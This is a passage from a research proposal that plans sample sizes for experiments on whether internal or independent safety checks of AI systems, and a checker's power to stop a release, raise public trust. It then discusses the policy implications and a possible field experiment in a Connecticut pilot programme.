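The difference in trust between an internal and an outside check is probably smaller than the difference between a check and no check. In the largest experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, a label raised ratings by about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. A study comparing internal and outside checks could reasonably aim to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, or 4 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 20.

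Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each of two groups is then approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. The number 1.960 comes from the 5% risk and 0.842 from the 80% power. Before rounding, the square of their sum is 7.849. For a difference of 0.2, the calculation is 2 × 7.849 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group. With 45 people per group, roughly the size of those in Zysk and colleagues' experiment, the chance of detecting such a difference is only about 16%.

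In the four-part design, half the participants read about an internal checker and half about an outside one. Comparing these halves requires 393 people in each, or about 197 in each of the four groups.

It takes many more people to find out whether the power to stop a release changes the effect of independence. Suppose that without this power, average trust is 50 for the internal checker and 52 for the outside one. With it, the averages are 53 and 59. Independence then adds 2 points without the power and 6 points with it. The difference between these effects, called an interaction, is 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

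An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random error of four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations would require 4 × 7.849 ÷ 0.04, or about 785 people in each cell and 3,140 in total. Detecting one of 0.1 would require four times as many people, about 12,560. A small experiment that finds no interaction is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

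The researchers could test calibrated trust with almost the same number of people. In each cell, half the participants would read about a thorough check, in which the checker repeated all the developer's tests. The other half would read about a shallow check, in which the checker only read a summary. This split would create eight cells of about 393 people each, or 3,144 in total. If an outside checker raises trust as much after a shallow check as after a thorough one, people are responding to the checker's independence and overlooking the quality of its work.

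#### Using the results

If independence raises trust but the power to stop a release doesn't, a developer could win public confidence by inviting outside monitors who can't make it change anything. Regulators would then have a reason to require that monitors have this power, because public pressure wouldn't lead developers to grant it. If the power raises trust no matter who holds it, developers would have a commercial reason to give their own safety teams a veto, and they should have to prove that those teams can actually block a release.

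If neither outside checks nor internal controls raise public trust, outside checks could still be worth having for the faults they uncover. But developers couldn't expect to gain trust by allowing them, so a law or a large customer would have to supply the incentive.

People paid to read an invented notice may react differently from people who need a job. A field experiment could avoid this problem without deceiving anyone. The developer's safety team and an independent institute would each run the same tests on a real hiring program. If their results matched, an employer could show each applicant a true statement about one of the two checks, chosen at random, with a link to both reports. The researchers would record how many people finished their applications and how many of those rejected appealed.

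A pilot programme in Connecticut could provide the setting for this experiment. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that in June 2026 the state's governor signed a law creating the programme, in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance goals set by the state. Officials could have these organisations repeat some of the developers' internal tests from the start, which would give researchers the matching pairs of internal and outside checks they need.
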